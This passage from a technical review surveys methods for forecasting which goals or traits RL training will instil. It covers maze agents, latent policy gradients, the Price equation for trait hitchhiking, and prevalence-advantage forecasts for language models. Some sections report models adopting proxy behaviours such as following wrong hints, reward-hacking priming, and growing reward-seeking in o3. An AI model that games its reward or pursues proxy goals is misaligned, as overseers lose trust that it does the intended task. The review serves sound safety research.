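Nothing in training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so the researchers first checked whether the agents had stable preferences. They gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, and predicted choices from the difference between two objects' scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is evidence of coherent preferences, but it isn't a forecast from training, because the scores come from the same agent's behaviour.

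Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Brown and Young link the stronger influence of shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, to classify by shape. But the agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* also used a convolutional network and mostly followed colour, so the type of network isn't enough to predict which feature an agent will follow.

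Early goals also left lasting effects. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

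### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten hidden numbers, written w. It simulates how training changes these numbers, then uses them to predict the agent's choices.

Each object has a value, which is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If a maze contains objects a and b with values v_a and v_b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is:

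P(a) = exp(v_a) / [exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of 0.

The feature values are S × w, where S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries control how readily the agent comes to value each feature. The other entries let training on one feature change the value of another, an effect Brown and Young had observed in the agents.

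To simulate a training stage without a distractor, the method adjusts w in small steps to increase this objective:

J = p + τ × h(p)

Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object, and h(p) is the entropy of that outcome, which is highest when p is 50%. The first term raises p and the second moves it back towards 50%. The constant τ sets the relative weight of the two terms, so it represents how imperfectly agents learn their goals.

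The direction of steepest increase in J is:

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

In this formula, v is the goal's value, φ lists its features (1 if present, 0 if absent) and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. Only the first two factors change during a stage, so w moves in a straight line. w stops when v reaches 1/τ, because the first factor is then 0. Brown and Young show that, of all the points where the goal has that value, w stops at the one closest to its starting point. Each stage therefore projects w onto a plane, and the next stage starts from there. A distractor adds a second direction of movement, so this description no longer holds.

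### A worked example

In this example, there are only two features, red and cross. S has diagonal entries of 2 and 3 and zeros elsewhere, so the value of red is 2w₁ and the value of cross is 3w₂. Both hidden numbers start at 0, and 1/τ is 1.3.

Training on a red cross moves w to the closest point where 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.3, which is w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.3. Red now has a value of 0.4 and cross 0.9. These values differ by a factor of 2.25, although the entries in S differ by a factor of only 1.5, because S affects both how far each hidden number moves and how much that movement changes the value.

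If blue and ring have no value, an agent choosing between a blue cross and a red ring has a predicted 50% chance of choosing the cross, 30% of choosing the ring and 20% of choosing neither. The prediction favours shape even though shape was no better than colour at identifying the goal in training.

Now suppose the agent trains on red diamonds first, and diamond has an entry of 2, like red. Each feature then contributes 0.65, half of the target value. When training switches to red crosses, red already contributes 0.65, so the agent has only 0.65 left to learn, of which 0.2 goes to red and 0.45 to cross.

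| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The agent that trained on red diamonds first now prefers the red ring to the blue cross, by 48% to 32%, although both agents finished by training on red crosses. The example also reproduces the other effects Brown and Young observed. Diamond still has value after the second stage, the shared colour becomes stronger, and the cross is worth half as much when it comes second.

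Brown and Young fitted a model to their agents in which τ is 0.698, which corresponds to reaching a lone goal about 81% of the time. The combined strength of each feature, which corresponds to the squared entries of 4 and 9 in the example, is 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. This order matches the preferences of the agents trained on red crosses and red diamonds, but the strengths were fitted partly to those agents' behaviour.

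### How good are the forecasts?

Of the model's 57 fitted numbers, 55 are in S, and the other two are τ and a common starting value for w. Brown and Young measured the prediction error as a KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and larger for a worse one.

| Version of the model | Held-out training histories | Two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, fitted to agents without |
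|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds values for pairs of features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Uniform guess | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The model predicts two-stage agents fairly well after being fitted only to one-stage agents, which is the most convincing evidence that it captures something about how preferences form. When fitted to all the data, it closes about 89% of the gap between a uniform guess and the best fit of any model that adds up separate feature values for each agent.

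But a uniform guess is a very weak baseline that doesn't even account for agents often reaching neither object. A stronger test would compare the model with a simple rule, such as predicting that a new agent will behave like the existing agent with the most similar training.

The model is also less accurate at predicting which of two objects the agent will prefer, which is the question that matters here. Its directional accuracy is 87.71% when the comparison includes the option of reaching neither object, but 79.03% when it covers only the two objects. On the second measure, the version that uses only the last goal scores 71.69%, and chance is about 50%. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, though its error on held-out agents is only slightly higher.

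Knowing the order of training improves predictions only a little overall. The version of the model that ignores order has a directional accuracy of 78.58%, less than half a percentage point below the full model, and almost the same error on held-out training histories. The difference is clearer when the model is fitted only to one-stage agents and then used to predict two-stage agents. Brown and Young conclude that order has real effects but accounts for little of the variation in preferences. They add that their model may not fully capture these effects.

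The 57 numbers come from the behaviour of trained agents, so a designer can't get them from the mazes or an untrained network. For a new game, network or visual feature, the designer would have to train and test another set of agents first. The experiment had only one run per training history, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from chance differences between runs.

### Measuring features before training

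Research on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, offers a way to measure some of this in advance. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could predict which of two features a language model would use after fine-tuning. The target feature always determined the correct label, and the spurious feature usually appeared with the target feature. In one task, the target feature was whether the subject and verb agreed, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence began with a particular word.

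Some training examples contained the spurious feature but not the target. A model that relied on the spurious feature would mislabel exactly these examples, so their share of the training data corresponds to α.

The researchers also measured how easily a model could extract each feature, using minimum description length. Here, description length is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels in blocks. Before each block, a classifier trains on the labels already sent and predicts the next ones. Accurate predictions reduce the number of bits, so a feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description length. The target's relative extractability is the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's.

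In an artificial task with sequences of ten numbers, the spurious feature was the presence of a 2, which had a description length of about 360 bits. When the target was the presence of a 1 (about 290 bits), the model stopped using the spurious feature once 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched (nearly 400,000 bits), the model kept making errors even when a large share of examples contradicted the spurious feature. The same α therefore had very different effects, which extractability helped to explain.

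They then fine-tuned five language models on 20 pairs of features in English sentences. For each pair, they recorded the lowest share of contradicting examples at which the model performed almost perfectly, similar to the thresholds in the maze experiments. This threshold tended to be lower when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract, models often used it even if no training example contradicted the spurious feature, so extractability can predict which feature a model will use when α is 0.

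These correlations can be used to rank pairs of features, but not to calculate the threshold in a new task. The researchers also tried only seven shares of contradicting examples, from 0% to 50%, so the thresholds are approximate. To measure extractability, someone has to name both features and build examples that separate them. Lovering and colleagues also say they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

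### Availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The researchers created data in which they could vary the two separately. They made a feature more available by amplifying its signal, which has the same effect as repeating it in the input.

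Networks often relied on the more available feature even when it was less predictive. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too much, even if the square was the better guide. Adding layers to a network increased this bias.

The researchers also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden units are linear, making a feature more available creates no bias towards it. With ReLU units, a common type that outputs 0 for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of:

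availability × μ

Here μ measures how predictive a feature is. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. In this simplified setting, the less predictive feature needs only about 24% more amplification to have the greater influence.

When two features are perfectly confounded, they are equally predictive, so only availability can distinguish them. For example, the extra dish channels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze made the dish more available.

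In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, the experimenters know each feature's availability because they set it. For ordinary images, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proposed a direct measurement:

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

The list g contains the label (+1 or −1) that a feature would give each image. K is the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one image changes the network's output for another. ‖g‖ and ‖K‖ are their overall sizes. Availability is high when training on one image also helps the network label others that share the feature, so the network learns that feature quickly.

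Lim and colleagues found that shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct labels on photographs of birds and celebrities. In an artificial task with a telltale patch in the corner of the image, availability rose with the size of the patch. But they identified the shortcut labels in the photographs by inspecting the predictions of trained networks, so that result explains which feature the networks relied on but doesn't predict it. They also found that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger feature dominates.

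### Recent forecasts from the starting model

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) did make the measurement first. They took facts a language model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab". After fine-tuning the model on some places, they tested whether it gave the right word for others.

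Before fine-tuning, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answers from the model's internal activations. Across 70 types of fact, this accuracy correlated with later generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. After they controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, how common the subjects were and the size of each set, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. But each task had only one pattern to learn, so the test doesn't show whether the measurement can predict which of two competing patterns a model will learn.

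It also compares different facts within one model, which may be easier than comparing training runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, the models differed only in their random seeds. Before fine-tuning, the researchers used a linear classifier to assess each model's internal map of a set of cities. The top tenth of models by this measure included 7 of the 15 that later generalized well, while a random tenth would include one or two. The other eight were outside the top tenth.

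The same experiments help answer the question of causation that Lovering and colleagues left open. When the researchers gave the network the cities' true coordinates throughout training, accuracy on the generalization test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates didn't help. In this task at least, what the network represents before fine-tuning affects how it generalizes, rather than only correlating with it.

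No study seems to have used extractability or availability, measured before training, to predict goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning. The dish maze would be a good place to try this. Researchers could measure how easily the untrained network extracts the cheese and the dish as the number of dish channels increases, predict the threshold in α for each version, and only then train the agents. In Brown and Young's mazes, they could check whether an untrained network extracts crosses more easily than red objects, and red objects more easily than diamonds.

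Proxies based on places would be harder to test than proxies based on objects. A classifier can learn to detect a cross in an image, but "go to the corner" concerns where to move, and an agent could follow it without using any feature of the cheese. An agent also chooses its own actions, so the situations it learns from change during training. A measurement on the untrained network might no longer apply by the time the agent has learned to reach the goal.

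## Can the starting model forecast what reinforcement learning will amplify in a language model?

An untrained maze agent moves more or less at random, so its behaviour reveals little about what it will do later. A language model, by contrast, has learned to predict vast amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, and has usually trained on example answers as well. Researchers can sample its outputs and count how often it agrees with the user, formats a reply as a list or admits that it doesn't know something. If they also know which outputs earn more reward, they may be able to forecast which of these behaviours will become more common.

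These forecasts are about traits rather than goals. A trait is a measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activations, and its level is the average score over many outputs. For example, if an output scores 1 for agreeing with the user and 0 otherwise, the level is the rate of agreement.

Researchers can track a model's traits without deciding what goal it is pursuing, but different goals can produce the same trait. A model might agree with users to please them or because users are often right, and the rate of agreement could be the same either way. Even a perfect forecast of that rate wouldn't show whether the model would still agree with a user who was obviously wrong.

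### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next under natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive the same equation for a language model in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Each pair of a prompt and an output corresponds to an individual, and each training update produces a new generation.

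Let p be the probability of a pair before an update and s its trait score. The weight ω is the pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before, so a pair with a weight of 2 has become twice as likely. The score may change too, from s to s′. The trait level is Σps before the update and Σpωs′ after it, so the change is:

ΔT = Σpωs′ − Σps = (Σpωs − Σps) + Σpω(s′ − s)

Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, so the average weight is 1. The expression in brackets is therefore the covariance of ω and s:

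ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω(s′ − s)]

The covariance, or selection term, is positive if the update makes outputs with the trait more likely. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same output. It is zero for a trait such as agreement, because a given reply either agrees with the user or doesn't, whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, because the same text may produce different activations after an update.

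Suppose a model guesses on four-option questions, and each prompt suggests an answer that is right half the time. The trait is choosing the suggested option. The table shows two possible updates, one that makes the model better at working out the answer and one that makes it start copying the suggestion.

| Output | Trait score | Probability before | Weight if it calculates | Probability after | Weight if it copies | Probability after |
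|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as suggested | 1 | 12.5% | 1.6 | 20% | 2 | 25% |
| Wrong, as suggested | 1 | 12.5% | 0.8 | 10% | 2 | 25% |
| Correct, not as suggested | 0 | 12.5% | 1.6 | 20% | 0.67 | 8.3% |
| Wrong, not as suggested | 0 | 62.5% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.67 | 41.7% |

If the model calculates, the average of ω × s is 0.125 × 1.6 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.30. Subtracting the starting level of 0.25 gives a covariance of 0.05, which matches the rise in the trait level from 25% to 30%. If the model copies, the covariance is 0.25 and the level rises to 50%. Accuracy increases to 40% in the first case and 33% in the second, so both updates could come from training that rewards only correct answers.

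Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for when a trait that the reward doesn't target becomes more or less common because it tends to occur in outputs that training makes more or less likely. They compare it to a Soviet experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and curled tails.

The first demonstration of the effect used a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. The table had 512 prompts with 16 possible outputs each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the output, but the trait was more common among high-quality outputs in some versions and among low-quality ones in others. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common in the versions where it started out linked to high quality and less common in those where it was linked to low quality. If no output had the trait at the start, its level couldn't change.

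### Following wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four possible answers. Each prompt contained a hint, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not it followed the hint.

The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, and one version had no hints. The researchers ran each version with three random seeds. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

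They tested the models on 512 other questions, with hints worded differently from those in training. Each question appeared twice, each time with a hint suggesting a different wrong option. They measured how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, then subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint suggested the other one. The result is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always follows them.

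The table lists the results alongside two numbers that can be calculated in advance. The first is the distinguishing share α, which is the share of questions with wrong hints, because each of those questions is a distinguishing level for the proxy "choose the suggested option". The second is the correlation between following the hint and answering correctly, for a model that guesses at random.

| Hints that are right | α | Correlation for a guessing model | Effect of wrong hints after training |
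|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −0.20 | Near zero |
| 25% | 75% | 0 | Near zero |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | Model follows almost every one |
| 75% | 25% | 0.67 | Model follows almost every one |
| 90% | 10% | 0.87 | Model follows almost every one |

In the mazes, an α between 1% and 10% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal. Here, the model adopted the proxy even though following it was penalized on half of the training questions.

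Soubki and colleagues don't explain why the behaviour changes between 25% and 50%, but their set-up suggests a reason. The prompt asked for a single letter and responses were limited to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), so the model had almost no room to work through the sum. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying hints that are right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, but copying hints that are right 50% of the time doubles the score. More generally, copying is the better strategy whenever the hints are right more often than the model is.

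The mouse in a maze can learn to follow the cheese, but a small language model may not be able to do the arithmetic. The definition of a distinguishing level compares the proxy with the best possible policy, which here answers every question correctly. α doesn't account for whether training is likely to find that policy. If it's unlikely to, a wrong hint still lowers the reward for copying, but there may be no better strategy that the model can learn.

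The training method may also have made copying hard to unlearn. It compares the eight responses to each question and does not update the model if they all earn the same reward. A model that copies the hint in 99% of responses will copy it in all eight responses to about 92% of questions, so it learns nothing from those questions, even when the hint is wrong.

This may not be goal misgeneralization, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task. A model that pursued correct answers but was bad at arithmetic would also follow hints that were right half the time, and it couldn't recognise the wrong ones in the test. A better test would use questions that the model reliably answers correctly without a hint, so that poor arithmetic couldn't explain why it chose a wrong option that the hint suggested.

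### Accounting and forecasting

In the hint experiment, the changes calculated from the Price equation were within 0.033 of the measured changes by the end of training, averaged over seeds. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update, and reward doesn't appear in it. The close match shows only that samples of about a thousand responses were enough to estimate the covariance accurately.

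Soubki and colleagues also needed the model from after each update, because a weight compares an output's new probability with its old one. They describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting. A forecast would need an extra assumption about how the weights and trait scores will change, because each update changes the model that produces the data for the next update.

Before training, researchers can measure how a trait correlates with reward in the starting model's outputs. Soubki and colleagues did this for internal traits in another model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which they trained on school-level word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into thousands of separate features. They tracked the five features that correlated most positively with correct answers (0.25 to 0.27), the five that correlated most negatively (−0.37 to −0.40) and five with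 almost no correlation.

They first trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so that the same text always received the same score. Over 20 updates, features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation less active, while the others stayed near their starting levels overall. The initial correlation was therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of change, but it did not indicate when the features would level off. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept rising after that.

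The correlation predicted changes less well when the researchers trained every layer. One feature had an initial correlation of 0.26 but became less active by the third update in all three runs. Selection raised its level by about 0.10, as the correlation would suggest, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15 because the network's response to the same text had changed. Transmission was on average about half as large as the total change for the five positively correlated features, but only about 2% as large for the negatively correlated ones. An auditor who looked only at the starting model would not have known about this difference.

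The correlations were also poor predictors of the size of the change. Among the five features with correlations of about 0.26, the effect of selection over those first three updates ranged from 0.10 to 0.43 in one run. Some of this spread may come from differences in how strongly the features activate. Selection also lowered one of the features with no initial correlation, by 0.14 in one run but only 0.01 in another. The runs started from the same model and used the same training set, so no forecast from the starting model alone could have matched both.

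The Price equation gives the total effect of selection on a trait but doesn't identify which parts of training caused it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper reports tests on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The goal is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove the cause. The framework is useful for diagnosis even if it can't predict a whole training run.

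### Prevalence and advantage

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a forecast for Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Beam learned from example answers in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers found that the fine-tuned model's behaviour helped predict the final model's, but that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common a behaviour was. They made better predictions by combining a behaviour's prevalence with its advantage under the reward.

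The training method, GRPO, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of outputs and has an average advantage of Ā, the model's tendency to produce it grows in each batch by:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here κη is a constant that reflects how fast the model learns. Suppose outputs with the behaviour earn g standard deviations more than outputs without it. Their average advantage is then g(1 − π), and that of the others is −gπ. Applying the formula to both and taking the difference gives the change in the behaviour's log-odds, L = ln(π / (1 − π)):

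dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

A behaviour spreads if g is positive, declines if g is negative and stays about as common as it was if g is about zero. Reflection measured π and g before training, using a few dozen groups of scored outputs. It fitted κη to one completed run and reused that value for the other runs.

A similar equation predicts that reward will rise in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within a group, because a model can learn only if some of its outputs do better than others. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The correlation was 0.46 when the predictor was instead pass@k, the share of tasks that the starting model solves at least once in k attempts.

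These figures are for reward, not traits. For misbehaviours, Reflection reports that the equation predicted whether each would become more or less common under different reward functions. It gives no error rate or list of misses, so we can't compare the forecasts with a simple rule such as "whatever the grader rewards will increase". Reflection also describes using the forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced overuse of templates and unnecessary formatting.

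In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the reward. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) predicts how, and by how much, an edit to this reward model will change each behaviour, using only the edited reward model's scores. Like Reflection's work on formatting, it varies the reward. Goal ambiguity instead concerns what happens when the reward stays the same and the training prompts change.

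### Rare behaviours

These forecasts are hardest for behaviours that are rare at the start. If g stays constant, Reflection's equation implies that a behaviour takes about eight times as long to reach 50% prevalence from 1% as from 10%, and about 76 times as long from 0.1%.

If each update instead multiplied the odds of the behaviour by the same factor, starting from 1% would take only about twice as long as starting from 10%, and starting from 0.1% about three times as long. A developer could then expect a rare misbehaviour to become dominant, whereas under the previous assumption they could expect it to stay rare.

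The multiplying rule has some support in theory. Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes the best policy under such a penalty as a well-established result. The policy reweights each output exponentially:

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05 and a behaviour earns 0.2 more reward than the alternatives, its odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A behaviour that starts at 1% ends at about 36%, while one that starts at 0.01% ends at about 0.5%. These figures assume that training finds the best policy, but after a limited number of updates the model may still be far from it.

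Rare behaviours are also hard to measure. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of outputs, forty groups of 16 outputs will contain no example of it about half the time, and a researcher who has seen no examples can't estimate how much reward it earns. Even small amounts of a behaviour can matter, though. *Wrong the Same Way* cites research in which adding about 1% of reward-hacking demonstrations to supervised fine-tuning primed a model to hack its reward during reinforcement learning.

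If the starting model never produces a behaviour, both formulas predict that it will never appear. Research on capabilities suggests that this is often nearly true. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), one study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Only 0–1% of the problems were solved by the trained model but not by the starting model. Reflection relied on the same idea to get Beam to admit ignorance. Beam rarely did so at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples, with answers declined in two-thirds of them, before rewarding the behaviour.

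That case also shows how an average advantage can be misleading. Reflection gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model always knows the answer to half of the questions and never knows the answer to the other half. Declining earns 0.5 less than answering on the questions it knows and 0.5 more on the others, so the average advantage of declining is zero and the equation would predict no change. But training could teach the model to decline exactly when it doesn't know the answer, which could raise the share of questions it declines from 10% to 50%.

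### When two behaviours earn the same reward

If the goal is exactly ambiguous, the intended behaviour and the proxy behaviour earn the same reward on every training prompt. The exponential formula then predicts that training won't change the ratio of their frequencies. For example, if the starting model produces one four times as often as the other, the trained model will too.

Ordinary training may instead widen the gap. Suppose 40% of outputs follow the proxy, 10% follow the intended goal and 50% fail. Successful outputs get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, so both kinds of success have an advantage of 1. In Reflection's formula for Δθ, the proxy behaviour gains four times as much as the intended behaviour in the first batch because it appears four times as often. *Wrong the Same Way* calls this rich-get-richer behaviour, and *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses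 it to argue that the model's state before reinforcement learning deserves close attention.

This suggests a forecast that α can't provide. When α is 0 and the starting model already shows both behaviours, training should widen the lead of the more common one. To make this forecast, researchers would need to tell the two behaviours apart in the starting model. The behaviours may look identical on the training prompts, so researchers would have to identify the proxy first and then use other prompts where the behaviours differ.

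### Behaviour on new prompts

Developers care most about what a model does outside training, which is harder to forecast. The Price equation applies to any fixed set of prompts, including ones that training never uses. Soubki and colleagues calculated it on separate test prompts in their experiments on language models. But forecasts rely on the link between reward and trait, which can be completely different on prompts outside training than on the training prompts.

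In the hint experiment, for example, all the test hints were wrong, so a guessing model would have a correlation of −0.33 between following the hint and being correct on the test questions. A forecast based on those questions would have predicted that the model would learn to ignore hints. When half the training hints were right, the correlation on the training questions was +0.33, and the model learned to follow hints. It then followed them in the test too, presumably because nothing in the prompt indicated whether a hint was right.

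So a successful forecast needs the correlation from the training prompts and some knowledge of which new prompts the model will treat the same way. The second is the problem of predicting how a learner generalizes, which neither the Price equation nor Reflection's equation addresses. Reflection's tests cover reward gains and misbehaviours during training.

In other cases, a trait that spreads in training doesn't carry over at the same rate. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied models that could solve problems with more than one pattern of reasoning. Problems suited to forward reasoning made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems. After reinforcement learning, the share of outputs that used forward reasoning closely matched that percentage. The model had learned to choose the pattern that suited each problem, but measuring only how often it used forward reasoning would suggest that training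 had made it prefer that pattern.

If researchers gave that model a new set in which only 10% of problems suited forward reasoning, we would expect it to reason forwards about 10% of the time. The hint-following model followed nearly every hint even when all of them were wrong. Both traits could reach 90% in training, so researchers can't tell from the level alone whether a trait is a fixed tendency or a sensible response to the training problems. They would have to record how the trait varies with the prompt.

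Varying the training prompts more widely helped in some of the mazes, but *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that it can also have the opposite effect. The model compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviours that earn reward without it. Reasoning about reward can be useful in every task, while a more specific habit may help in only a few. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

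This forecast from the starting model extends beyond any one task, but the evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found signs of growing reward-seeking during the training of OpenAI's o3. vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Testing the toy model properly would require measuring how common reward-seeking was in each starting model and how varied the training tasks were, then checking whether o3 and Olmo 3 fall on opposite sides of the predicted line.

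## How can ambiguity be measured when nobody has listed the proxies?

A researcher has to choose which traits to track, just as a designer has to name a proxy to calculate α. But an agent may learn a proxy that nobody considered. Without a list of proxies, a designer can still count how many goals fit the training levels, train several models to disagree in new situations, or search for levels where the agent does badly.

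### Counting the goals that fit

To count goals, the designer starts with a space of possible goals and removes every goal that training would discourage. Suppose a maze contains cheese, a dish, a key and a chest, and an episode ends when the mouse reaches any object or corner. The space has eight equally likely goals, one for each object and each corner. In every training maze, the cheese lies on the dish in the top-left corner, and the key and the chest are elsewhere. A mouse that headed for the key, the chest or one of the other three corners would earn nothing, which rules out five goals. The cheese, the dish and the top-left corner remain.

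The entropy of the probabilities p(g) measures the remaining uncertainty about the goal:

H = −Σ p(g) × log₂ p(g)

The training levels narrow eight equally likely goals to three, which reduces the entropy from 3 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The levels have therefore supplied about 1.42 bits of information about the goal.

This calculation treats all eight goals alike, so nobody has to suspect the dish or the corner in particular. But the result depends heavily on the space and probabilities the designer starts with, as the table shows for the same training levels.

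| Goals the designer considers | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, equally likely | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| 64, equally likely, with a separate target for mazes with red walls | 6.00 | 4.58 |
| Eight, with cheese at 65% and the others at 5% each | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Eight, with the key at 93% and the others at 1% each | 0.56 | 1.58 |

In the second row, the goal can depend on the colour of the walls, which are always grey in training. The mouse could have any of eight targets in grey mazes and any of eight in red ones, making 64 combinations. Training leaves three possible targets for grey mazes and all eight for red ones, so 24 combinations remain. The levels still provide 1.42 bits of information, but the remaining ambiguity is almost three times as large. The designer could make this ambiguity as large as they liked by letting the goal depend on more features that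 never vary in training.

In the last row, the entropy rises even though fewer goals remain. The designer was almost certain that the mouse would go for the key, but training rules out that goal and leaves three others that are equally likely.

The count also ignores how often each level occurs. A single maze in a million with the cheese and dish away from the corner would rule out the corner as a goal, although mice that train on far more of these mazes can still learn to go there. One remedy is to keep every goal the agent can pursue in training while losing little reward. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) define a similar set for classifiers, the ε-optimal set, which contains every function whose average error on the training distribution is at most ε. In the two-place maze, with ε = 0.02, this rule would keep the corner until more than 2% of mazes had the cheese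 elsewhere. The count would then depend on α, but the designer would have to know the training tolerance in advance.

### Differences that never matter

Rewards can take any value, so there are usually infinitely many reward functions to count. Amin and Singh measure their volume instead. In their set-up, an observer watches an agent follow a policy π that is optimal in some environment. A reward function R, written as a list with one number per state, fits this behaviour if the following holds for every action a:

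(P_π − P_a) × (I − γP_π)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows π or takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The last two factors give the value of each state under π. So the inequality means that, on average, taking action a for one step never leads to more valuable states than following π does.

Each inequality removes part of the space of reward functions, and each new environment adds more inequalities. The remaining volume, weighted by a prior, is the probability that a reward function drawn from that prior fits all the behaviour. A designer who knows the intended goal could calculate the best policy for that goal in each training level, then use the same test to find which other goals fit those policies.

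Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is that two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For rewards attached to states, they prove that this happens only when one reward function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. They remove these duplicates by rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1. The second source is the choice of environments, which accounts for any remaining ambiguity.

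A reward function that gives every state the same reward fits any behaviour, so no number of environments can rule it out. The definition of a distinguishing level does rule it out, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes might ignore the cheese.

In a single environment, many more differences are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe them exactly. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies if there is some way to assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that, for every action,

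E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

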